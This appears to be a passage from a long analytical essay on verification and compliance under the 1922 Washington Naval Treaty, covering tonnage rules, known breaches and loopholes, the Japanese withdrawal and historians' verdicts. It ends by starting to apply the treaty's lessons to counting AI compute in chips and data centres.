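Standard displacement, which left out fuel, was a compromise. Somogyi and Blanton explain that the obvious measure would have included some of a ship's fuel. The American delegates objected that their ships needed far more fuel to cross the Pacific than, say, Italian ships needed in the Mediterranean, so an American ship of the same official tonnage would have had less weight left for guns and armour. Leaving out fuel was fairer, but it made the official figure hard to check from outside, because no ship went to sea with empty tanks.

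### Who watched the yards

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), collects officials' views from the period on whether a battleship could be hidden. In 1921 the British Admiralty expected that "it would not be long before" it heard of a new one from some source. The French thought it rather difficult to lay a keel "without the world knowing it", and the Americans considered capital ships easy to count. In 1932, with the treaty nine years in force, the Admiralty still called inspection "clearly unnecessary" for checking the number of ships and the size of their guns.

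Much of the information was public. Legislatures voted the money for battleships, and newspapers reported on the ships' progress. According to the naval affairs site CIMSEC, American attachés in Tokyo around the time of the conference relied heavily on the English and Japanese press and on the Japanese navy's own professional journals. Codebreakers and spies supplied more. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency found that attachés rarely complained of lacking the information to judge compliance, with one exception in the Pacific islands. The scarcity of complaints is only limited evidence that they had enough information, because an attaché who had missed a ship would not have known to complain.

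### A secret battleship

Suppose that Japan had secretly laid the keel of a 35,000-ton battleship in January 1926. The treaty let a power lay down a replacement 17 years after completing the old ship and bring it into service after 20, so the drafters evidently expected construction to take about three years. Italy's schedule, reproduced by ibiblio, allowed four. Assuming three years favours the cheat, as does assuming that the yard already had a long enough slip. Suppose also that foreign governments had only a 5 per cent chance each month of learning about the battleship, which is a low guess for a ship that size.

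| Months after keel-laying | Chance that one ship is still secret | Chance that two ships in separate yards are both still secret |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 54% | 29% |
| 24 | 29% | 9% |
| 36 | 16% | 2% |

By the fourteenth month, the ship is more likely than not to have been discovered, and it still needs almost two years of work. If the United States immediately started building a ship in response, Japan would have its extra battleship for about fourteen months before the American one was ready. If Congress took six months to approve the money, that lead would be twenty months.

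During that time Japan's tonnage would be 64 per cent of America's instead of 57, still below the 70 per cent that the Japanese navy had calculated it needed. Two secret ships would bring Japan to 71 per cent, but the chance of finishing both unseen would be about one in forty.

The United States could also have done more than match the ship. It could first have protested or called for a conference. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency notes that, by ordinary treaty practice, a breach by one party released the others as soon as they detected it. The Americans could then have laid down several battleships for Japan's one and started work on a base at Guam. Japan would have gained a short lead but lost the two things it most wanted from the treaty, the limit on American battleships and the ban on new fortifications at Guam.

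A secret battleship was also of little use in peacetime. It could not deter anyone who did not know about it, and a navy could not run trials or train the crew at sea without revealing it.

A patient government could have improved its odds by first stockpiling armour plate and heavy guns, which the treaty did not limit. A yard that already had them could have finished a ship sooner after laying the keel. That would have given rivals less time to react, though they might have noticed the orders.

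### The warning built into the exit rules

A government that wanted to build openly beyond the limits had to wait for the treaty to end. The treaty could end no earlier than 31 December 1936, and only if a power gave notice by the end of 1934. Otherwise, it would continue until two years after a power gave notice. One power's notice ended the treaty for all five, and they had to meet in conference within a year of that notice.

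The two-year notice period was shorter than the time it took to build a battleship, but a power had to wait it out before it could start building beyond the limits. If construction took three years, a power that gave notice at the end of 1934 could not lawfully have a new ship outside the limits before the end of 1939. Its rivals could spend the first two of those years drawing plans and voting money, then lay their own keels on the same day it did.

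Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty. It had begun designing the giant battleship *Yamato* that year, which was not a breach. Some writers have cited the ship as proof that Japan cheated, but Major Jon Hoffman, who taught history at the U.S. Naval Academy, replies that Japan did not lay her keel until 1937, when the treaty no longer applied. She joined the fleet only in December 1941, seven years after the notice. Other governments learned from the notice that the limits were ending, but not how large a ship Japan was designing.

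The treaty also let a power at war suspend most of its obligations until the fighting ended, if it judged that the war affected its naval defence. It had to notify the others, but there was no waiting period. The two years of warning were therefore guaranteed only in peacetime, although even a government at war needed years to build a battleship.

### What an observer could not see

Attachés could count ships and judge the calibre of their guns. They could not weigh a ship, but they could estimate its weight from its dimensions, because a ship displaces its own weight of water and 35 cubic feet of sea water weigh one ton. For example, a hull 600 feet long, 65 feet wide and 18 feet deep below the waterline might fill about half of a box with those measurements. The ship would then weigh 600 × 65 × 18 × 0.5 ÷ 35, or roughly 10,000 tons, the treaty limit for a cruiser.

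The ship's length and width are fairly easy to estimate from a quay or a photograph. The draught is harder because it changes with the load. If the ship sits two feet deeper, it weighs at least 1,100 tons more, but an observer cannot tell whether the extra weight is fuel, which the treaty left out, or armour, which it counted. Somogyi and Blanton suggest that a navy could report a false draught and hide an excess of perhaps 30 per cent before the cheating became obvious.

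Armour thickness and engine power were harder still to judge from outside. The treaty mostly avoided this problem for new ships by limiting neither, so designers could divide the permitted weight as they liked. It did forbid changes to the side armour of existing ships, a rule that rivals would have found hard to check.

British officials regarded small excesses of tonnage as marginal, which was reasonable for one ship but less so for a whole fleet. Japan's ceiling of 315,000 tons allowed nine replacement battleships. If each had been 10 per cent overweight and the American ships had kept to the limit, Japan would have had 66 per cent of the American tonnage instead of 60. At 30 per cent overweight, it would have had 78 per cent. The main reason this didn't happen was the naval holiday, which a treaty signed at London in 1930 extended to 1936. It allowed almost no new battleships, so there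 was little opportunity to build overweight ones.

### Breaches and loopholes

The navies cheated, mostly on smaller ships. A breach here means a ship that broke the treaty's rules, and a loophole means one that followed the treaty's wording but defeated its purpose.

| Ships | Treaty figure (tons) | Actual figure (tons) | Breach or loophole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's *Zara*-class cruisers | Limit of 10,000 | 11,300 to 11,700 | Breach |
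| Several Japanese cruisers | Limit of 10,000 | Up to 3,000 more than declared | Breach |
| Italy's *Littorio*-class battleships | Limit of 35,000 | Over 40,000 | Breach |
| The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* | Limit of 33,000 | 36,000 | Disputed |
| Britain's *Nelson* and *Rodney* | Limit of 35,000 | Within the limit, leaving out protective water | Loophole |
| Japan's carrier *Ryūjō* | Carriers counted only above 10,000 | About 7,900 as planned | Loophole |

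Britain learned about Italy's *Zara*-class cruisers through an accident. In August 1936 an aviation fuel tank exploded aboard one of them, the *Gorizia*, off Tangier, and she put into the British dockyard at Gibraltar for repairs. British officials examined her in dry dock and concluded that she was over the treaty's 10,000-ton limit. She had been in service for more than four and a half years and was about 1,700 tons, or 17 per cent, too heavy. Britain made no formal complaint, probably because the excess was not worth a quarrel when the treaty had less than four months to run. The clearest breach of the limit on battleships was Italy's *Littorio* class. Italy laid down the first of these ships in 1934, while the 35,000-ton limit was still in force, and completed them in 1940, after it had expired.

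An American plan from April 1922, reproduced in the Naval Historical Center's *U.S. AirPlane Carriers No. 1 & 2*, shows a battlecruiser converted to a carrier, with a displacement of 38,830 tons in normal condition and exactly 33,000 by the treaty's definition. The finished ships exceeded the 33,000-ton figure by 3,000 tons. The treaty let navies add up to 3,000 tons to existing ships for protection against aircraft and submarines, and the United States maintained that this also applied to carriers under conversion. Somogyi and Blanton note that American records continued to list the ships at 33,000 tons, with an asterisk. The American reading was strained, because the clause was about rebuilding ships already in service.

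The British battleships *Nelson* and *Rodney* had side compartments that the crew could fill with water to absorb the blast of a torpedo. The treaty's definition of standard displacement included drinking water for the crew and excluded reserve water for the boilers, but did not mention water used as protection. The British left this water out of their displacement figures and used the weight elsewhere.

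The Washington treaty defined an aircraft carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so smaller carriers did not count towards Japan's 81,000-ton allowance. Japan laid down the *Ryūjō* in November 1929 to take advantage of this. The other powers quickly saw the problem, and the London treaty closed the loophole the next year, before the ship was launched. During construction, the navy doubled the number of aircraft she was to carry. This required a second hangar on top of the first and left her barely stable in rough seas. Modifications in the mid-1930s made her safer and raised her standard displacement to about 10,400 tons.

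Japan later built the seaplane tenders *Chitose* and *Chiyoda* to be easily converted into carriers, and converted both during the Second World War. An attaché could have counted the tenders without learning that they were designed for conversion.

Some disputes were open disagreements about what the rules meant. The treaty forbade changes to the "general type of mounting" of an old battleship's main guns. Raising the guns to a steeper angle increased their range, and the powers disagreed over whether that counted as such a change. According to Somogyi and Blanton, the Americans at first thought the treaty ruled it out and the British did not. Hoffman writes that Britain later protested at how far the Americans had gone in modernising their ships.

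The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency concluded that the signatories appeared to have honoured the Washington treaty. They did keep to the limits on the number of capital ships, but Italy and Japan built cruisers heavier than the treaty allowed. Naval Gazing (2019), a naval history blog, acknowledges extensive cheating but says it is unfair to call the treaties ineffective. No power secretly added a battleship to its fleet, which is what mattered for reassurance.

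### Japan's mandated islands

The American navy had only one serious complaint about missing information, which concerned the former German islands that Japan held under League mandate. From the late 1920s, American officers suspected Japan of fortifying them. No foreign naval observer could visit, and Japan admitted only a few civilians. Officers who had scorned inspection gradually came to want it.

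The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency reported in 1968 that Japanese records did not support the suspicions. The agency treated the alleged construction as a breach of Article XIX, although the ban came from the mandate. The finding is reasonable evidence that Japan kept its word while the naval treaty was in force, but records can be incomplete, and a harbour or airfield built for civilian use can later serve a fleet.

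The records came too late to reassure anyone. The study found that the suspicions helped convince American officials that Japan was unlikely to honour any treaty. Japan may have lost a good deal of trust over fortifications that did not exist. It could have let visitors in to show that it had not built them, but they would also have seen harbours and anchorages that an American fleet would need in a war. The United States had a similar worry about its own islands, since inspectors in the Philippines might have shown Japan how weak the defences there were.

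### Why battleships needed no inspectors

Coe and Vaynman build a general theory around this problem. Monitoring has to reveal enough to assure one side that the other is keeping the agreement, but not so much that it exposes weaknesses an enemy could exploit. When no level of monitoring meets both conditions, the two sides go on arming, even if each would be better off with a deal.

Their model includes a condition for a deal without inspectors. Leaving out the cost of the weapons and the discount on future gains, it is:

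[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G

λ (lambda) is the chance that a cheat completes a new weapon in a given month, and τ (tau) is the chance that the other side detects an unfinished attempt in that month. S is the most the cheat could lose if the deal collapsed, and G is what it would gain from having the weapon. The left side is the expected punishment, and the right side is the temptation. λ appears on both sides because completing the weapon also reveals the cheating.

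In the example of the secret battleship, S is 10, G is 25 and the monthly chance of detection is 5 per cent. A battleship takes 36 months to build, so λ is 1/36. The expected punishment, 0.76, is greater than the temptation, 0.69, so the government keeps its word. If a factory could turn airliners into bombers in three months, λ would be 1/3. With the other values unchanged, the punishment would rise to 3.7 but the temptation would rise to 8.3, and the government would cheat. To prevent that, the chance of detection would have to be at least 75 per cent a month, which would probably require inspectors in the factories.

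Coe and Vaynman give roughly this explanation for why the powers limited battleships between the wars but not armies or air forces. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to military production, and conscription gave a country trained men it could call up quickly. A battleship had no civilian version and took years to build.

The Allies had imposed inspection of land and air forces on Germany after the war, so it was possible. But British ministers did not want it at home. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that inspectors would discover how low some stocks of war material had fallen, and the next year the minister in charge of the navy spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty of 1925 to help France against a German attack, and ministers feared that the French would stop believing the promise if they saw how low those stocks were. Inspecting shipyards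 would have raised a similar difficulty, since an inspector sent to measure a battleship could also look at a submarine being built beside it.

The theory better accounts for how a battleship treaty could work without inspectors than for which ships the treaty covered. Cruisers were also visible and slow to build, yet the powers set no limit on their total tonnage in 1922, mainly because Britain wanted about 70 of them to patrol its empire. The London treaty later limited cruisers, again without inspectors.

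A study by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency explains compliance differently. It found no meaningful link between supervision and compliance. Germany repeatedly broke its limits under the strictest inspection of the period, while the naval powers mostly kept theirs without any inspection. The study attributes this difference to the Allies having imposed Germany's limits, whereas the naval powers had negotiated their own. This is fairly consistent with the model, in which a government that gains little from a deal has little to lose by cheating. Inspectors detected Germany's violations, but the Allies could punish them only with measures as drastic as occupying German territory, which Britain in particular thought excessive.

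## What happened to the rivalry, 1922 to 1936

### Battleship building stops

In November 1921 the United States had fifteen capital ships under construction and Japan had five. Only three of the twenty entered service as battleships. Four became aircraft carriers, the American *Lexington* and *Saratoga* and the Japanese *Akagi* and *Kaga*. The other thirteen were scrapped or sunk. Over the next fifteen years the American, Japanese and British navies laid down only two capital ships, Britain's *Nelson* and *Rodney*, both in December 1922. Britain began its next two on 1 January 1937, the day after the limits ended.

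The Admiralty had expected the three navies to have far more modern battleships. John Maurer's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer cites a forecast that Admiralty staff prepared for the British delegation. It projected that by 1928 Britain would have 13 capital ships designed after Jutland, Japan all 16 ships of its eight-eight fleet, and the United States 24 modern ships. The American figure must use a looser definition of a modern ship, since the 1916 programme had only 16 ships. Under the treaty, Britain and the United States had three post-Jutland ships each and Japan had two. The forecast assumed that all three legislatures would keep funding construction, which was doubtful. Yet even half the forecast total would have been about three times as many modern battleships as the treaty allowed.

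### How much of the saving came from the treaty

Naval budgets fell sharply in the year after the conference, and so did most other government spending. The table compares naval spending with spending on forces that the treaty did not limit. The British figures are actual spending and the Japanese ones are budgets. The American figure, from the Evening Star's *America's Finances* (1923), combines the Army and Navy.

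| | 1921–22 | 1922–23 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| British navy | £76.0 million | £58.5 million | −23% |
| British army | £86.0 million | £50.2 million | −42% |
| British air force | £13.6 million | £9.0 million | −34% |
| Japanese navy | 499 million yen | 394 million yen | −21% |
| Japanese army | 273 million yen | 253 million yen | −7% |
| American army and navy | $930 million | $725 million | −22% |

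Britain would have cut naval spending in these years even without a treaty. In 1919 the government had told the forces to assume that the Empire would fight no great war for ten years (Costlow 2022, *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary of the 1922 Washington Naval Conference*). It then cut the army and air force more than the navy. Between 1920–21 and 1923–24 army spending fell by 72 per cent and naval spending by 42 per cent, so the navy's share of the defence budget rose from a third to almost half.

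Much the same was true in the United States. The Treasury Department recorded ordinary federal spending of $6.1 billion in the year to June 1920, $4.5 billion the following year, and $3.2 billion in the year to June 1922. More than half of that fall came before Harding sent out invitations to the conference.

In Japan the navy lost three times as large a share of its budget as the army, which suggests that naval limitation mattered more there, but the cuts began before the treaty. Warshipsresearch's *Japanese preliminary defence budget 1922-1923 reduced* (2022) reports, from a note the Dutch embassy in Tokyo sent home, that the government first planned to give the navy 479 million yen for 1922–23, then cut 85 million in November 1921 without touching the eight-eight programme. Hughes spoke that month, so ministers may already have guessed that they could stop building.

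Japan saved money by cutting its navy, but it had to spend some of the savings on scrapping ships. In July 1922 the Press Association's *Japanese Navy* reported that draft estimates for the following year cut construction and maintenance by about £14 million, but set aside £6 million for scrapping and for the building that the treaty still allowed. The net saving was about £7 million, and the navy was to lose 700 officers and 3,000 petty officers. By the middle of the decade its budget was about 240 million yen, roughly half the level of 1921. About two-fifths of that fall was planned before anyone signed the treaty. The treaty explains at most the other three-fifths, and some of that was due to the earthquake that wrecked Tokyo and Yokohama in September 1923. The government at the time credited the treaty. *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023) quotes the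 prime minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, telling the Diet, "We can reduce military expenditures and have a little surplus for the future."

The treaty did more to prevent new spending than to cut existing budgets. In February 1921 Churchill wanted Britain to begin about four capital ships a year for four or five years. At Asquith's figure of £30 million for four, this would have raised the British navy's annual spending in the mid-1920s by about half. The four G3 battlecruisers alone would have added about 15 per cent while they were being built. Post-war cost-cutting explains most of the fall in naval budgets, at least in Britain and the United States, but the treaty helps to explain why they stayed low. British naval spending remained between £50 million and £60 million a year until 1935, even as the fleet's older battleships came closer to needing replacement.

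### What the treaty left uncounted

The British and the French refused Hughes's proposed limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines, even though the limits were lenient. The plan printed with the speeches of Harding and Hughes let a navy over its allowance keep the extra ships until the end of their service life, set at 17 years for a cruiser and 12 for a destroyer or submarine.

Britain had accepted equality with the United States in battle fleets but objected to it in the rest of the navy. According to Maurer's chapter, the Admiralty was aiming for more than twice as many cruisers as the United States. Cruisers protected merchant shipping, and Britain had far more of it, on far longer routes.

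France refused any limit on smaller ships because it had already lost an argument about battleships. Its delegates wanted a battle fleet as large as Japan's and resented being put level with Italy. The Americans were willing to allow France a larger fleet, since that would have weakened Britain's position in Europe, but Britain and Italy were not. France had no building programme to bargain with and could not afford one, so it gave way. It could afford smaller ships, however. Cruisers and submarines would keep it ahead of Italy and give it some leverage over Britain, which German submarines had come close to defeating a few years earlier. British ministers in turn refused to limit anti-submarine ships while France could build unlimited submarines.

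Hughes had exempted naval aircraft because commercial ones were so easy to adapt. A limit on naval aircraft would have meant little unless it also covered airliners, mail planes and the factories that made them. Merchant ships could also be adapted for war, and Hughes did propose rules on converting them. But gun mountings on a liner are visible, while a mail plane that could carry a torpedo might look no different until the torpedo was attached.

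The treaty limited aircraft at sea indirectly, by capping carrier tonnage. This restricted the number of carriers but not the range or payload of their planes, both of which improved quickly. Twenty years after Hughes's speech, planes from Japanese carriers, including the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, mainly targeting its battleships.

The next table gives the number of ships in service in 1922 and 1931, to show how the navies used the freedom they had kept.

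| | British Empire | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 30 to 18 | 31 to 18 | 18 to 10 |
| Aircraft carriers | 4 to 8 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 5 |
| Cruisers | 51 to 53 | 9 to 19 | 12 to 37 |
| Destroyers | 201 to 148 | 316 to 309 | 58 to 105 |
| Submarines | 93 to 59 | 104 to 107 | 24 to 67 |

The cruiser row is the least reliable. The American, Japanese and French totals all jumped in 1925, apparently because the compilers changed how they classed old ships. The destroyer and submarine figures are clearer. Britain let its wartime flotillas shrink and the United States kept what it had, while Japan nearly doubled its destroyers and nearly tripled its submarines. Japan had started far behind, and even in 1931 it had only a third as many destroyers as the United States. But its officers had lost the argument over battleships, and they were plainly compensating with destroyers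 and submarines.

### The race in 10,000-ton cruisers

With no cap on cruiser numbers, every navy assumed that its rivals would build to the treaty's maximum of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, and built to that limit itself. Most British cruisers from the end of the war displaced between 4,000 and 5,000 tons and carried 6-inch guns. Between 1927 and 1930, Britain and Australia completed thirteen ships of 10,000 tons with eight 8-inch guns each. Construction rose from about a quarter of British naval spending (£14 million) in 1922–23 to over a third (£21 million) in 1925–26, although some of that money went to the battleships *Nelson* and *Rodney*.

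Sadao Asada, whom Costlow quotes, says that Japan took the world lead in heavy cruisers. Its cruisers were faster than the American ones and had more guns and longer range, and the Japanese navy meant them as substitutes for the battleships it could not have. Stephen Roskill, the historian of the British navy between the wars, concluded that the conference had ensured a substantial increase in the size and armament of cruisers.

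The treaty probably hastened the growth of cruisers, but that growth was already under way. Britain had several cruisers of 9,750 tons with 7.5-inch guns when the conference met. The treaty set its ceiling just above the largest of them, which gave every designer the same target.

The cruiser race was also much smaller than the battleship race it replaced. Hector Bywater, a naval journalist of the time, called the Anglo-German competition before 1914 a "mere bagatelle" beside the battleship programmes of 1921. The thirteen British and Australian cruisers came to 130,000 tons, less than the 172,000 tons of the four battlecruisers that Britain had given up.

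### Geneva, 1927

President Calvin Coolidge invited the other four naval powers to extend the Washington ratio to smaller ships. France and Italy declined. The United States, Britain and Japan met from 20 June to 4 August 1927, according to the U.S. State Department's *Three-Power Conference at Geneva for the Limitation of Naval Armament*.

Britain and the United States could both accept equality in cruisers, but they could not agree on how large the equal fleets should be.

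| | American plan | British plan |
|---|---|---|
| Cruiser tonnage for each | 300,000 | 560,000 |
| Ships it wanted for itself | 25 of 10,000 tons, plus smaller ones | 70, averaging 8,000 tons |
| Limit on new ships | Keep 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns | Lower both |

The Americans wanted a few large ships that could cross the Pacific, where the freeze on fortifications had left them short of bases. The British wanted many ships to patrol trade routes, and because they had bases all over the world, their ships could be smaller and cheaper. Parity at the British figures would have required the United States to build nearly twice the tonnage it wanted, while parity at the American figures would have required Britain to give up ships it thought it needed to avoid starving in a war. William Bridgeman, the minister who led the British delegation, refused any parity that meant reducing the British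 fleet. Japan mainly wanted to avoid another 60 per cent ratio, but the talks collapsed before its objections mattered.

Anglo-American relations in these years were at their lowest just after Geneva, according to Christopher Hall's Oxford thesis, *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (1982), the fullest source used here on the later conferences. In early 1929 Congress voted for fifteen more heavy cruisers. The two countries had quarrelled about the terms of a limit, and had no dispute that anyone expected to fight over. In this case, trying to limit ships made relations worse than not trying would have. The battleship agreement survived the quarrel.

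### London, 1930

The stock market crash of October 1929 made saving money urgent again, and both countries had new leaders. President Herbert Hoover and Ramsay MacDonald, the British prime minister, settled the cruiser question before and during a conference in London. The treaty of 22 April 1930 allowed the United States more heavy cruisers and Britain more light ones, and for the first time it set totals for every class of warship, including submarines.

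| Tons allowed | United States | British Empire | Japan | Japan's share of the American total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers (guns above 6.1 inches) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| All four | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 70% |

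The three powers agreed to extend the naval holiday and to cut their battle fleets at once to fifteen, fifteen and nine ships. France and Italy could not settle their rivalry and stayed outside the new totals, so a safeguard let any of the three exceed its limits if an outsider's shipbuilding threatened it.

Japan did well out of this. It got 70 per cent overall, which its navy had failed to get in 1922, and equality in submarines. The treaty limited it to 60 per cent in heavy cruisers, but the United States promised to delay its last three, which would keep Japan at or near 70 per cent until the treaty expired. The Naval General Staff still objected. Its chief, Katō Kanji, had wept over the Washington ratio. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi overrode the staff and ratified the treaty. Kanji resigned, and the opposition in the Diet accused the government of usurping the emperor's command of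 the armed forces. In November a young nationalist shot Hamaguchi at Tokyo station, and he died of the wound the following August.

By 1930 the dispute was partly about whether civilians could decide the size of the navy at all. The 70 per cent ratio should have largely met a purely military objection.

### How Japan left

Katō Tomosaburō had foreseen that problem. The navy minister who accepted the ratio became prime minister in June 1922 and wanted to open his old post to civilians. He died in August 1923, a week after the treaty took effect, and the post stayed closed to them. The men he had trained, known as the Treaty Faction, ran the Navy Ministry for the rest of the decade. Their opponents, the Fleet Faction, gathered around Kanji and were stronger among officers at sea. As commander of the fleet in the late 1920s, Kanji put his crews through punishing exercises so that their skill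 would make up for the shortage of ships. Yamamoto Eisuke, who held the same command in 1930, complained of the strain and blamed the Washington Conference and the "civilian desk officers" in the ministry.

In September 1931 Japanese army officers staged an explosion on a railway in southern Manchuria and used it as an excuse to seize the region. Naval limits had almost nothing to do with this. Maurer's chapter attributes Japan's turn to the army's fear of Chinese nationalism and to the effect of the Depression on Japanese politics. The limits did make it harder for other countries to respond, because an American fleet without a base west of Hawaii could not easily have threatened Japan, although there is little sign that Hoover would have tried.

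The people who had kept Japan within the limits then lost power. In May 1932 a group of young naval officers murdered the prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi. Ōsumi Mineo, a navy minister sympathetic to the Fleet Faction, pushed the leading treaty officers into retirement in 1933 and 1934. The navy's share of government spending rose from 15 per cent in 1931 to over 25 per cent in 1936. Money for building warships more than doubled between 1933 and 1935, from 78 million yen to 176 million, while every limit was still in force.

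On 29 December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. At a second London conference a year later, it asked for the same upper limit for all three navies. Britain and the United States refused, and the Japanese delegates walked out in January 1936. The limits ended on 31 December that year.

Maurer and Maurer attribute the decision to a change in what Japanese officers believed about the United States. Tomosaburō's successors no longer thought a naval race hopeless, because they believed American wealth would matter little if American politicians would not spend it on ships. For several years, events supported this view. The United States had not built up to its treaty limits, and President Franklin Roosevelt at first responded to the walkout with restraint, hoping to draw Japan back into negotiations.

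The Fleet Faction had disliked the ratio since 1922, so the limits did give it a motive for leaving, but for twelve years it was unable to act. It gained the power to do so after the Depression discredited the civilian politicians who had held the navy back, and assassins frightened or killed several of them.

### What historians have made of it

Opinions of the treaty have tended to change with current events. Ernest May's foreword to Goldstein and Maurer describes how commentators in the 1920s saw Hughes as a model of courage, while those in the 1930s called the conference wishful thinking. In the late 1940s, sceptics cited the conference to argue against plans for international control of atomic weapons. In the 1970s Hedley Bull, an Oxford political scientist, warned American and Soviet negotiators that limits on battleships had pushed navies towards carriers and submarines. This is a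 reason for some caution about any verdict, including recent ones by people with views on nuclear treaties.

**The conference reassured the rivals for a decade.** Maurer's chapter argues that it headed off an "incipient cold war" between Britain and the United States. The political scientist Emily Goldman also considers it a success in *Sunken Treaties* (1994). She credits that success to the link between ship limits and the political settlement in the Pacific, and thinks the later conferences did worse because they negotiated only over ships. The best evidence for the conference's success is government spending. The United States stayed below its treaty allowance for years, and Britain let its destroyer and submarine fleets shrink. Neither would have done so if it had feared an early attack by the other.

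The treaty reassured admirals less than it reassured treasuries. Asada found that Japan's defence planners stopped calling the United States a hypothetical enemy and began to treat war with it as inevitable, even as the treaty was making an attack across the Pacific impractical for either side. Britain and the United States eventually learned to trust each other, after a bad quarrel. Between the United States and Japan, the treaty did little more than remove the fear of a sudden jump in the other side's battleship strength.

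Bruce Berkowitz suggested in *Calculated Risks* (1987) that the treaty may have been irrelevant, because voters would not have paid for the ships anyway. Costlow, a nuclear policy analyst and former Pentagon official, agrees, arguing that arms control usually ratifies decisions governments have already made. A remark by Katō Tomosaburō, Japan's navy minister, is good evidence for this view. On hearing of the American invitation, he said that there was no chance of building Japan's eight-eight fleet and that he wanted to scrap it.

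Maurer replies that hardly anyone expected deep cuts. Lloyd George had twice failed to get a naval agreement in 1919, first at the Paris peace conference and then through a special envoy to Washington. The American navy's senior board wanted to finish the 1916 programme as part of any deal. Lord Beatty, the head of the British navy, assumed that the Americans would finish it, and the British government was resigned to building at least eight new ships. Japanese officers had drawn up plans for smaller versions of the eight-eight fleet. On this evidence, an agreed build-up, like the nuclear agreements of the 1970s, was more likely than deep cuts. Time was also short. Maurer estimates that another year of work would have brought five more American battleships and two battlecruisers past the halfway mark, and the trouble over the *Mutsu* had shown how hard it was to give up a nearly finished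 ship.

Maurer's argument is stronger than Berkowitz's. In 1921 the American, British and Japanese governments each wanted to stop building, but they continued because none would stop alone. Berkowitz is right that the United States would probably not have finished its whole building program, but Britain and Japan had to plan as if it would.

Some writers argue that the limits **weakened the democracies**. Robert Gordon Kaufman argues in *Arms Control during the Pre-Nuclear Era* (1990), and Costlow repeats, that Congress put off new ships because it expected the next conference to limit them, and that American restraint tempted Japan instead of calming it. Costlow quotes a Japanese government paper of September 1941 which warned that the American navy would overtake Japan's after the following autumn. Japan attacked before that could happen. Corelli Barnett, a British historian, went further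 and called the conference one of the great catastrophes of English history. He thought Britain should have kept its alliance with Japan and built more warships.

Maurer shares part of this view. He defends the treaty in the 1920s but calls clinging to it in the 1930s a serious blunder. He thinks Britain and the United States should have taken its collapse as a signal to rearm. Beatty's 1921 warning also proved sound, because British yards lost some of their capacity to build big ships during the long building holiday.

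The argument is weakened by the fact that the limits seldom held the democracies back. A navy that builds less than a treaty allows is short of money or political support, and abolishing the treaty provides neither. British naval spending rose by 61 per cent between 1932 and 1936, while the limits were still in force. The expectation of further treaties probably did make it harder for admirals to ask for money, but the slump and public dislike of armaments would have made it hard anyway. Barnett's alternative would also have required Britain to outbuild the United States, to which it owed its war debts, while allied with Japan, which attacked it in 1941.

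Asada is the main authority for the view that the ratio insulted Japan and strengthened its hard-liners. His evidence is the bitterness of Kanji and his followers, who called 5:5:3 an unequal treaty and spent a decade trying to undo it. The complaint was easy to explain to the public, since anyone could see that three was less than five. Costlow links the ratio to the political murders of the 1930s, although he says a prime minister was killed in 1936, when the rebels' attempt in fact failed.

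Ian Gow, Kanji's biographer, thinks Asada exaggerates the quarrel. In his account the two Katōs worked together to get a 70 per cent ratio, and Kanji praised the treaty in public whatever he felt about it. The timing also counts against Asada's view. The Treaty Faction kept control of the ministry through the 1920s, when the memory of Washington was fresh, and the violence came after the London treaty had given Japan better terms. The Japanese army is perhaps the most telling comparison. No treaty limited it or assigned it a ratio, yet its officers turned to conspiracy and murder at least as readily as the navy's did. A higher ratio at Washington would have deprived the Fleet Faction of its main grievance, but is unlikely to have kept the army out of Manchuria.

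## Can AI compute be counted as battleships were?

The Five-Power Treaty named the 70 capital ships its members could keep, and foreign attachés checked the list by watching shipyards. A limit on AI compute would need a list too. Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres, large buildings that supply thousands of chips with electricity and cooling.

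The fullest plan for limiting AI compute is a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute wants governments to stop anyone from building AI much more capable than people. The draft's notes cite the naval treaty as a precedent for requiring governments to give up what they already have and for exchanging inventories.

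### Choosing a unit

Chips are the closest equivalent to ships, since each is a manufactured object that can carry a serial number. But one new AI chip may do five times the work of another. Data centres also differ in computing capacity, and the boundaries between them are not obvious. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, usually treats buildings under the same owner or operator as one site if they are less than 10 km apart. Electrical power is easier for an outsider to estimate, but it measures the chips' energy use rather than the amount of computing they do.

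Operations, the individual calculations a chip performs, come closest to what negotiators would want to limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, describes thresholds in total operations, which suit a limit on training a single model, and in operations per second, which suit a limit on hardware.

Even operations are not all alike, because chips work faster on shorter numbers. Nvidia's H100 chip performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit ones. American export rules therefore use "total processing performance", which multiplies the speed by the length of the numbers. An H100 scores about 15,800 either way. In most estimates, analysts convert every chip into H100-equivalents, much as navies measured every ship in tons.

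### Two stocks of chips in one unit

Two sites show how much the conversion matters. In spring 2026, SpaceXAI started running a second batch of 110,000 Nvidia GB300 chips at its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), the batch added 278,000 H100-equivalents and needed about 250 megawatts. Huawei is putting up a building in Inner Mongolia that should open in 2028 with about 76,000 of its own Ascend 950DT chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that these will add 37,000 H100-equivalents and need 135 megawatts.

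The table converts Huawei's chips into GB300s so that the two stocks can be added together. Measured by operations, for example, Huawei's chips are equivalent to 37,000 ÷ 278,000 × 110,000, or about 15,000 GB300s.

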